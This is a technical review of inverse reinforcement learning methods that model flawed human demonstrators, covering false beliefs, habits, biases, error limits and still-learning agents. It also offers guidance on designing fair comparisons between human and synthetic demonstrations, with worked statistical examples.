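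The learner can't simply fit the pilot's beliefs to what happened after each action, because the outcomes show the real physics and not what the pilot expected. Reddy and colleagues therefore use the pilot's choices on tasks with known rewards:

1. They record the person on several tasks, such as landing at different sites.
2. They fit a model T of the outcomes that the person expects, shared by all tasks, along with a separate Q-function for each task.
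3. They keep T fixed and use it in place of the real dynamics when inferring the reward for a new task.

The fitting step minimises

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²,

where π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). The first term is small when the Q-functions explain the recorded actions. In the second term,

δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − E[r + γV(s′)],

where the average is over the next states s′ that T predicts. This term is small when the Q-values are the ones a planner would calculate if it believed T. The number ρ sets how strictly the Q-values must agree with T.

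With only one training task, the fit can go badly wrong, because a model in which every action leads straight to the goal makes any behaviour look reasonable. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using several tasks with different goals, since one action can't lead to all of them. They can also require the person's expectations to be a mixture of outcomes that some action could produce. The method could in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues' learned planner also worked best when some rewards were known.

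The reward inference experiments used only simulated users, who moved around a grid and held false beliefs about what their actions did. Maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards when it treated the users' beliefs as correct, and succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred for them. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. The simulated users had exactly the flaw that the method assumes, since they planned almost optimally for a false model of the world.

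Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play a lunar-landing game with nine possible landing sites. The method could adjust seven settings of the game's physics, including engine power and speed. The players' actions best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one. They consider this plausible because the players seemed to underestimate gravity and because slower motion would have given them more time.

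They used the fitted model to assist the players, without inferring a reward. Each time a player chose an action, the program predicted the state the player expected to reach and took whichever action would actually lead closest to it. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions per minute, up from 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

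This is evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't prove that the model describes what the players believed. A person who reacts late may also play as if the game were slower. Because the program could change only the physics, it would have to treat late reactions as a mistaken belief about speed. The assistance might also have helped just by slowing the craft, and a comparison with an assistant that did only that could have tested this. Players may also have improved through practice, since the program needed recordings of unassisted play before it could assist.

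An error in the inferred beliefs matters more for IRL than for assistance. An assistant that slows the craft can help even if the inferred beliefs are wrong. But an IRL learner that wrongly attributes late reactions to a belief about physics may predict the wrong behaviour when the task changes, and then infer the wrong reward.

### Habits instead of independent mistakes

Neither a false belief nor Boltzmann noise describes a person who knows two routes to work and always takes the slightly longer one. Boltzmann noise treats each morning as a new draw, so a model that knows the person's reward keeps predicting the shorter route. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that a person draws a whole policy and keeps using it. The probability of a policy is proportional to

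exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is its expected return. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as in the usual Boltzmann model, but a mistake now tends to recur. This formula multiplies a starting distribution over policies, which Laidlaw and Dragan chose to favour policies that take mostly the same action in a given state.

Suppose we use their starting distribution, with β = 1 and the shorter route worth 2 more than the longer one. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives the longer route a probability of 12% every morning. The policy distribution gives it 20% on the first morning, but 93% after the person has taken it four times in a row.

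A real task has too many policies to list, so a neural network approximates the distribution over them. The network receives the current state and a list of random numbers, z, and outputs action probabilities. Each value of z produces a different policy. On a small grid with an obstacle between an apple tree and a basket, for example, one of the two numbers in z came to control which way the walker went around the obstacle on the way out, and the other controlled the route back.

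Training rewards the network for producing policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. This requires the reward and a simulator, but no human data. To predict a particular person's actions, the program can estimate which values of z fit their actions so far. Alternatively, it can generate thousands of simulated episodes and train a second network on them to predict the next action from everything before it.

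Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings from an earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, in which pairs of people played Overcooked, a game about cooking and delivering soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model and a policy trained for optimal play predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a BC model trained on many other human games, even though it adapted to each player only during an episode of less than three minutes. Estimating z explicitly worked worse than using the second network.

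Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners to play with simulated people drawn from each model. They tested these partners with a behavior-cloned model of human players. The partners trained with the policy distribution earned more reward than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model in every layout. Partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train. Another possible reason is that a single model cloned from many players has fewer personal habits to adapt to than a real person.

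This model's advantage in prediction therefore holds for real people, but only when the reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain people's behaviour even with the correct reward, it can't infer that reward from the behaviour. That is too strong, because Skalse and Abate show that the model is robust to mistakes as long as the best actions remain the most frequent. But the argument does apply to a person who habitually takes the worse route.

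They leave reward inference to future work, but the route example suggests what might change. Suppose an observer knows that one route is worth 2 more to a person but not which one, and considers both equally likely. After the person takes the longer route once, the odds that they value it more are 7.4 to 1 under the ordinary Boltzmann model and 3.9 to 1 under the policy distribution. After four such trips, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 and 6 to 1. The ordinary model treats the trips as four independent pieces of evidence, while the policy distribution allows that they may be one habit.

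More caution would keep an observer from mistaking a habit for a preference, but it would also make real preferences harder to infer, since a person who prefers the longer route also takes it every day. To tell the two apart, an observer might need to see the person in new situations where the old habit doesn't apply.

### Several demonstrators with different flaws

When several people demonstrate the same task, a learner can also use the differences between them. In IRLEED, a method that Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced, demonstrator i acts on a reward

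r + εᵢ,

where r is the reward that everyone is supposed to pursue and εᵢ is that person's bias. A separate βᵢ sets how reliably the person chooses actions that score well under the biased reward. Someone can therefore be precise but pursue slightly the wrong thing, or pursue the right thing erratically.

The method extends maximum-entropy IRL. For each demonstrator, it computes the policy implied by the current r, εᵢ and βᵢ, and compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's actual totals. It uses the difference to adjust the demonstrator's εᵢ and βᵢ. To adjust r, it adds up the differences across demonstrators, giving more weight to those with a higher βᵢ.

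Behaviour alone doesn't determine how to divide a person's apparent reward between the shared reward r and the personal bias εᵢ. The method could set r to zero and explain everything with personal biases. For complex tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large biases, but when everyone errs in the same direction, the penalty can move their common error into r. Suppose an outcome is worth 2, and three equally precise demonstrators act as if it were worth 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The squared biases are smallest when the shared value is the average of these, 1, so the method would learn 1 instead of 2 and treat only the differences between the demonstrators as bias. Comparing people with one another therefore won't reveal a mistake they all make, such as misjudging gravity in the same direction.

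In the grid experiments, the biases were random with an average of zero, so they tended to cancel out across the five simulated demonstrators. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. In one illustrated case, the demonstrators visited one corner too often, and ordinary IRL overestimated that corner's value. IRLEED removed this error. The grid was the only environment in which Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards.

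For harder tasks, the researchers built the method on IQ-Learn. The table compares the two methods when trained on recordings alone. The landing scores are multiples of the best demonstrator's return, and the scores for the two Atari games are in-game returns.

| Task | Demonstrators | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing | Programs with bias and noise | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Lunar landing | Programs with bias only | 0.99 | 1.14 |
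| Lunar landing | Programs with neither | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Space Invaders | Synthetic expert | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders | People | 179 | 123 |
| Space Invaders | Synthetic expert and people | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert | Synthetic expert | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert | People | 809 | 1,087 |
| Qbert | Synthetic expert and people | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED's advantage was largest in the landing game, where the simulated flaws matched its model especially closely. Beliaev and Pedarsani created a biased pilot by adding the output of a random network to an expert's Q-values, and their implementation of IRLEED also represents a bias as a network added to the Q-values. The advantage disappeared when the demonstrators were flawless, as expected.

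On human data alone, both methods did poorly in both games, and IRLEED did worse than IQ-Learn in Space Invaders. Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute the low scores to the recordings, which came from screenshots of web browsers and differed from the simulator in colour and sampling rate. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how people choose.

Adding the human recordings to the synthetic ones raised IRLEED's return by 18% in Space Invaders and 16% in Qbert, but IQ-Learn's by only about 1% or less. IRLEED can treat the two sources differently, which clearly helped. However, the experiment seems to have treated all the human players as one demonstrator, so it doesn't test whether the method can tell skilled people from unskilled ones. The improvement may instead come from handling the mismatch in colours and timing. The improvement is also in game scores, and nobody checked whether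 the inferred reward was closer to the true one.

### Limits on error instead of a model of noise

Two papers from May 2026 avoid the assumption of a demonstrator with a fixed level of noise, but neither tests its method on people. One is by Kim and colleagues, whose results with programmed demonstrators on the portal grid were much better than those of maximum-entropy IRL. Instead of modelling how a demonstrator makes mistakes, their method needs a limit on how costly the mistakes are. For demonstrator k, it accepts every reward under which

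best possible return − return of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ,

where εₖ is the declared limit (here ε is a single number, not a biased reward). It then keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator.

Suppose there are three routes, whose rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator always takes route 1 and has a limit of 0.1, so the reward for route 1 must be within 0.1 of the best route's. Rewards of (1, 0, 0) are possible. If a second demonstrator with the same limit always takes route 2, the reward for route 2 must also be within 0.1 of the best, which rules out (1, 0, 0) but allows (0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding demonstrators never makes the set of possible rewards larger.

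Many rewards usually satisfy the conditions, including the useless one that gives everything the same value. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a deliberately poor baseline, such as a policy that acts at random. The conditions and the advantage are both linear in the reward, so standard linear programming can find this reward on a small grid.

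An advantage of this approach is that the same limit covers short-sightedness, habits and false beliefs, as long as they don't make the demonstrator lose too much reward. But the limit is hard to set. If the true rewards in the route example are (0.65, 0.35, 0), the second demonstrator loses 0.3 by taking route 2. A declared limit of 0.1 would then rule out the true rewards, and no further demonstrations could bring them back. A limit of 1 would avoid this error but would rule out nothing.

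Kim and colleagues proved that their method can recover suitable rewards without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to rule it out. In the grid experiments they set every limit to 0.1, even for the demonstrator who knew all twenty portals and so acted optimally. The method still worked well, which suggests that the limits needn't be exact.

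In both the grid task and the arithmetic task for a language model, the demonstrators were programs with partial knowledge. The resulting flaws don't follow a formula built into the method, so the test is fairer than one that adds the kind of bias the method assumes. But the programs were consistent, and each demonstrator on the grid followed the best route it knew. People may make mistakes whose severity varies from day to day.

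If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. With people, that requires a performance measure that doesn't depend on the unknown reward. Practice tasks with an assigned score could give a rough limit, as long as people's mistakes on the real task reduce their reward by a similar amount.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

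Each partly trained simulated pilot in Hong and colleagues' experiment had a fixed policy, whereas a real beginner improves while the experimenter is recording. Reddy and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a person's beliefs stay the same during the demonstrations, which they consider reasonable after some practice. The other paper from May 2026, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what works. For example, a person might watch films in several genres before discovering a preference for thrillers. The observer sees which films the person chooses, but not the reward the person gets from each one.

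Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, which may explore in any way as long as its average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In a problem with a single state, the observer can predict that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 choices, an observer who acts on these predictions loses at most 101.

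Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or may like all genres equally, since the behaviour is optimal either way. An observer could predict that this person will watch thrillers but wouldn't know what to recommend when there are none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can guarantee recovering the full reward from a no-regret learner.

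The other kind of learner chooses with Boltzmann noise, based on estimates that approach the true values over time. Here the observer can count how often each action occurs and estimate its reward as

R(a) = (1/β) [log p(a) − average of log p],

where p(a) is the share of choices that went to action a and the average is over all the actions. (The estimate can also include a constant, which doesn't affect the differences.) The early mistakes distort the estimate but gradually lose their influence. Suppose one action is worth 2 more than another, β = 1, and the learner picks at random for the first 100 choices before learning the difference. The observer estimates the difference at about 1.68 after 1,000 choices and 1.96 after 10,000.

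The observer has to know β, as with any Boltzmann model, and has to see every action at least once. The accuracy guarantee is also much weaker if some actions are rare. If the learner takes an action only 1% of the time, the error bound is around 100 times as large as it would be without the factor for rare actions. Similar results hold for tasks with many states, but the observer needs to see enough choices in each state.

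Abdel Sadek and colleagues report only mathematical results and no experiments with people or programs, so there is no measured gain to compare with those of the other methods. They acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because it eventually estimates every value correctly. A player who still misjudges gravity after hundreds of landings doesn't fit this model, and recording more of that player's landings wouldn't remove the error.

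## Designing and judging a comparison

In the studies so far, human and synthetic demonstrations usually differed in several ways at once. On the Adroit door task, where the best settings changed with the demonstrator, people earned less reward than the RL-trained expert, took longer, and decided for themselves when to stop. An experimenter can separate the effects of these differences by running the same methods on a series of demonstrators for a single task, changing as little as possible from one demonstrator to the next.

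### A series of six demonstrators

1. A sampler draws each action from exactly the distribution that the method assumes. If the method fails here, the cause is the program, the optimiser, a shortage of data, or a reward that behaviour doesn't determine.
2. An RL-trained expert does the task well but follows the assumed rule only approximately. A worse result than with the sampler suggests that the method is sensitive to small departures from that rule.
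3. A weakened expert is an RL-trained policy that earns the same average return as people. Comparing it with the full expert shows the effect of lower skill.
4. A simulated biased agent also earns that return, but its mistakes follow a known bias such as short-sightedness. Comparing it with the weakened expert shows the effect of consistent mistakes.
5. One person adds whatever the programmed bias leaves out, including habits, pauses and private goals.
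6. Several people add differences between people.

The Adroit comparison lacked a weakened expert as a control. Suppose random play scores 0, the full expert scores 100 and people score 60. A learner scores 90 after training on the full expert's demonstrations and 54 after training on people's, a loss of 36 points. The same learner is then trained on demonstrations from an expert weakened to score 60. If it scores 57, low skill can account for 33 of the 36 lost points. If it scores 80, as it might when the weakened expert's mistakes are random and average out, low skill accounts for only 10, and the other 26 must come from something else about the human demonstrations.

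The experimenter should match the success rate and episode length as closely as possible, as well as the average return. An early checkpoint might earn 100 in 60% of episodes and nothing in the rest, while people finish every episode slowly and earn 60 each time. A method that learns from failures would then do better with the checkpoint for reasons unrelated to human behaviour. Comparing two ways of weakening the expert, such as using an early checkpoint and adding random actions to a good policy, also helps. If the results are very different, the way the expert fails matters as well as how much it earns.

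*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each limited to searching a certain number of moves ahead (its depth). These versions chose the same move as a human player 33–41% of the time. The shallowest version agreed with people more often than the depth-5 version but less often than the depth-15 version, so reducing the engine's skill didn't reliably make its moves more human. This is useful to an experimenter because a weakened expert has human-level skill without the human pattern of mistakes.

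Choosing the same moves as a person is also only part of behaving like one. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses move agreement as its main measure, but notes that its authors knew of no engine that modeled how long people think or when they resign. People demonstrating robot tasks also pause and choose when to stop.

When a comparison pits one human demonstrator against several, the total amount of data should stay the same. A learner could get 200 trajectories from one person, or 20 from each of ten people. It is best to repeat the one-person condition with every participant, because a single volunteer may be unusually skilled or easy to copy.

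### What to hold fixed

The start states should be the same for every demonstrator and every learner. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues explain in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that using the same random seed doesn't guarantee this. If one learner has a larger network than another, it draws more random numbers during setup. The simulator then takes its start state from a later point in the random sequence, so the learners begin in different states. Giving the learner and the simulator separate seeds prevents this.

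The transitions should also be the same, so people and programs should use the same version of the simulator, with the same physics and frame rate. Episodes should have the same time limit and end for the same reasons. If people can press a button to stop, the programs should have a stop action too, or the experimenter can cut every recording at the same event.

Giving the person and the program the same action interface is harder. Patterson and colleagues point out that a person playing an Atari game has to see the screen, react and press a controller, with a delay at each stage, while a program has none of these constraints. The experimenter can impose some of them on the program by sending its commands through the same input device with the same delay.

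An experimenter can measure the effect of the interface by having the synthetic expert use the same one as people. Suppose a learner scores 80 with the synthetic expert's demonstrations and 50 with people's, but people used a keyboard while the synthetic expert controlled each joint directly. If the learner scores 65 when the synthetic expert also uses the keyboard, the keyboard accounts for half of the 30-point drop, assuming it hampers people and the synthetic expert equally. When this test isn't possible, the experimenter can draw conclusions only about people using a keyboard and can't attribute the drop to human decisions.

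Each method should get the same tuning budget. Patterson and colleagues treat trying six values of a single setting as equivalent to trying three values of one setting combined with two of another. Researchers also tend to know their own method better than its rivals. A freely available version of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, looked far worse than a supposedly new method on a lunar-landing task until Patterson and colleagues retuned it. They suggest giving the rivals a small advantage, so that any lead the researchers' own method still has is more convincing.

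The experimenter also has to decide which data to tune on. Tuning separately for each demonstrator shows how well a method can do with each. Tuning on synthetic demonstrations and then switching to human ones shows how well the method works for someone who adopts published settings. Both experiments are reasonable, but they can give different rankings.

Tuning hyperparameters on the ground-truth reward uses information that nobody would have in practice. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured the effect by training more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks. They repeatedly drew 25 random settings and chose the best by either the true return or a substitute that needs only demonstrations. The best substitute was the distance between the states the learner visited and those the demonstrator visited. Settings chosen this way gave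 returns similar to the demonstrator's. On the Adroit tasks, however, choosing by the true return produced much higher scores, which would overestimate how well the methods work when the reward is unknown.

All the demonstrators in that study were programs. A person's demonstrations may include states that the learner has no time to reach, as on the door task. The setting with the smallest distance might then not open the door most reliably. An experimenter with human data and an instructed score could check this by choosing the settings before using the score.

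### Two percentages for the same learner

The learner that earned 54 after training on people's demonstrations reached 54% of the RL-trained expert's return, but 90% of its own demonstrators'. Both percentages come from the formula

(learner − random play) / (reference − random play),

with the expert as the reference in one case and people in the other. Subtracting random play matters when it earns something. If it earned 20 instead of 0, the same learner would be at 42.5% of the expert and 85% of its demonstrators.

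The percentage of the expert's return is the right figure for judging performance on the task or choosing between sources of data. Suppose another learner earns 80 after training on the expert's demonstrations. It is clearly better at the task than the learner trained on people, even though it reaches only 80% of its demonstrator's level and the learner trained on people reaches 90%.

The learner's return as a percentage of the demonstrators' return is the right measure of imitation, because an imitator can't normally learn skills that its demonstrators lack. Hussenot and colleagues used this measure. It becomes unstable when the demonstrators barely beat random play. For example, if the demonstrators' return is 5 and the learner's is 8, the learner scores 160% although it can hardly do the task.

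In IRL, a learner can outperform its demonstrators. If a method infers the right reward from people who earn 60, a good planner using that reward could earn close to 100. A result of 60 would be disappointing, even though it matches the demonstrators. The expert's return, or better still the exact optimum, is therefore a more useful reference. Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting both a random baseline and an "oracle" that has information the learner lacks. A planner with the ground-truth reward can serve as the oracle.

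### Ten people, 200 trajectories

Suppose ten people each record 20 trajectories. These 200 trajectories carry less information about people in general than one trajectory from each of 200 people would, because each person's trajectories resemble one another. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters (here, people).

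If returns have a variance of 100, of which 30 comes from differences between people and 70 from differences between one person's trajectories, ρ is 0.3. The variance of the overall average is then

30/10 + 70/200 = 3.35.

Independent trajectories would give an average with a variance of 100/n, which equals 3.35 when n is about 30. A standard formula gives the same answer directly. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m trajectories per person, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance, so the effective number of trajectories is

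200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 200 / 6.7 ≈ 30.

More recording by the same ten people would hardly help, because it reduces only the 70/200 part of the variance.

| People | Trajectories each | Total | Effective number at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |

The effective number always lies between the number of people and the number of trajectories, a range that *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes for patients in medical practices. For 200 recordings from ten people, it would be ten if each person always produced the same trajectory and 200 if people didn't differ from one another at all. The factor of 6.7 applies only to 20 trajectories per person, and for this reason *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*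 warns that design effects don't carry over easily to other settings.

The calculation concerns how precisely an average describes people in general. Discarding 170 trajectories would still deprive a learner of repetitions that help it copy each person and distinguish habits from slips. The correlation ρ depends on what the experimenter measures. People may differ greatly in speed but hardly at all in success rate, so a pilot study should estimate ρ for the outcome that matters.

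An analysis that ignores clustering makes results look too certain. In the example, it would put the standard error of the average return at 0.71 instead of 1.83. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in real data from language models on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and a paper on human demonstrations could likewise report the number of people next to the number of trajectories.

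### Hold out whole people

If a method is meant for new people, it should be tested on people who are not in the training data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, show how much this can matter. They trained a program to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensors of 30 people. When they split the recordings at random, the error rate was 2% even with data from two people. When they tested the program on people left out of the training data, the error rate was 27% with data from two people and fell to about 7% with data from all 30.

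A random split lets the program use what it has learned about a particular person. Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with four people who walk at different speeds, two of whom have Parkinson's disease. A program trained on nine recordings of each person can recognise who is walking in the tenth, and so identify who has the disease without having learned anything about it. Similarly, an IRL method trained on 19 of a person's 20 trajectories could predict the last one from that person's habits, even if the reward it inferred was wrong.

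With ten people, the experimenter can train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat this for each person. Anything estimated from human data, including β, the learner's settings and the strength of a bias, has to come from the nine. The right split depends on the claim, as Saeb and colleagues stress. A method meant to keep predicting the same person should be trained on that person's earlier trajectories and tested on later ones.

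In a published reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, M. A. Little discusses a problem that remains even when a learner is tested on people held out of the training data. If, for example, the only careful drivers in the training data also happen to prefer the left-hand route, the learner may confuse care with a preference for the left. Testing on a new person can reveal this mistake, but correcting it requires more varied training data.

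### Testing for a change of ranking

When a comparison moves from synthetic to human demonstrations, a change in the methods' ranking matters more than a drop in their scores. If every method lost 30 points, synthetic demonstrations would still identify the best one.

Suppose an experimenter collects demonstrations from ten RL-trained experts, each from a separate training run, and from ten people. The experimenter trains methods A and B several times on each demonstrator's data separately, averages each method's scores, and subtracts B's average from A's to get one difference per demonstrator. The standard deviation of the differences is 6.3 points among the experts and 9.5 among the people.

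| Demonstrators | A | B | A − B | 95% interval for A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RL-trained experts | 90 | 80 | +10 | 5.5 to 14.5 |
| Ten people | 60 | 65 | −5 | −11.8 to 1.8 |

A's advantage changes by 15 points, with an interval of about 7 to 23, so it clearly depends on the demonstrator. To establish that the ranking changes, the experimenter has to show that A is better with the experts and B is better with people, but the interval for people still includes zero. If the experimenter tested 40 people and found the same averages and spread, the interval for people would be −8.0 to −2.0, which would establish the reversal for this task.

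If A led by 10 points with both the synthetic experts and people, its lead could still be statistically significant only with the experts because the human data were noisier. A difference in significance is therefore also not enough to infer a reversal.

Subtracting one method's score from the other's for each demonstrator makes the test more sensitive, because a demonstrator who is hard to learn from lowers both scores and subtraction removes much of this shared effect. Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the difference rather than separate intervals for each method, which can overlap even when one method is reliably better. An interval for the difference also shows whether it is large enough to matter.

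The comparison uses ten synthetic experts for the same reason it uses ten people. If all the synthetic demonstrations came from one expert, repeated training runs would measure how much the learners vary, but not how the ranking would change with another expert. The evidence for the reversal between cloning and BCQ on robomimic is similarly limited, because its error bars come from three training runs on each dataset and don't include variation between operators.

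Bootstrapping is an alternative when the scores are far from a bell curve. The experimenter draws ten people at random with replacement, keeps all the data from each, recalculates A − B and repeats this thousands of times. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 2,000 such resamples of training runs and counts how often a rival matches or beats the leading method. With more than two methods, the same procedure can show how often each one ranks first, second and so on, as in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022). *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals for scores across a set of tasks were too narrow with three runs per task but good with ten. It also warns that bootstrapping is less useful for a single task with few runs.

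Five methods form ten pairs, and searching all ten makes it more likely that a reversal will turn up by chance. Patterson and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction as the simplest remedy. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs would get 0.5% instead of 5%. It is usually better to name one pair in advance and say why its order should change.

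Patterson and colleagues are sceptical of rankings, because results on a few tasks are weak evidence about other tasks, and think explanations generalise better. The series of six demonstrators can help explain why a ranking changes. If B overtakes A as soon as the expert is weakened, low skill is enough to cause the reversal, and it may recur with any weak demonstrator. If B overtakes A only with the biased agent, consistent mistakes are the likely cause. If the order changes only with people, the programs lack something about human demonstrators that affects the ranking.

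### Questions to ask about a paper

- Who or what produced the demonstrations? If it was a program, does it choose actions in the way the method assumes?
- Did the researchers measure return, task success, predicted actions or the inferred reward?
- What does a score of 100% refer to, and what does random play earn?
- What else differed between the human and synthetic data, such as episode length, input device or number of trajectories?
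- Which data did the researchers use to choose the settings, and did they look at the ground-truth reward?
- How many people took part, and did any of them appear in both the training and test data?
- If people had an instructed score, what evidence is there that they pursued it?
- If the ranking changed, do the intervals lie on opposite sides of zero, and do they include differences between demonstrators?

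The table lists the broadest claim that a good result with each type of demonstrator can support. For human demonstrators, a good result means recovering a score they were instructed to pursue or predicting new choices.

| Demonstrator | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Sampler from the assumed model | The method works when its assumptions hold |
| RL-trained expert | The method works with skilled behaviour from that kind of training |
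| Expert weakened to human return | The method tolerates low skill of that kind |
| Simulated biased agent | The method can handle that bias at the strengths tested |
| One person | The method works for that person on that task |
| Several people, tested on people held out of training | The method is likely to work for similar people on that task with that interface |
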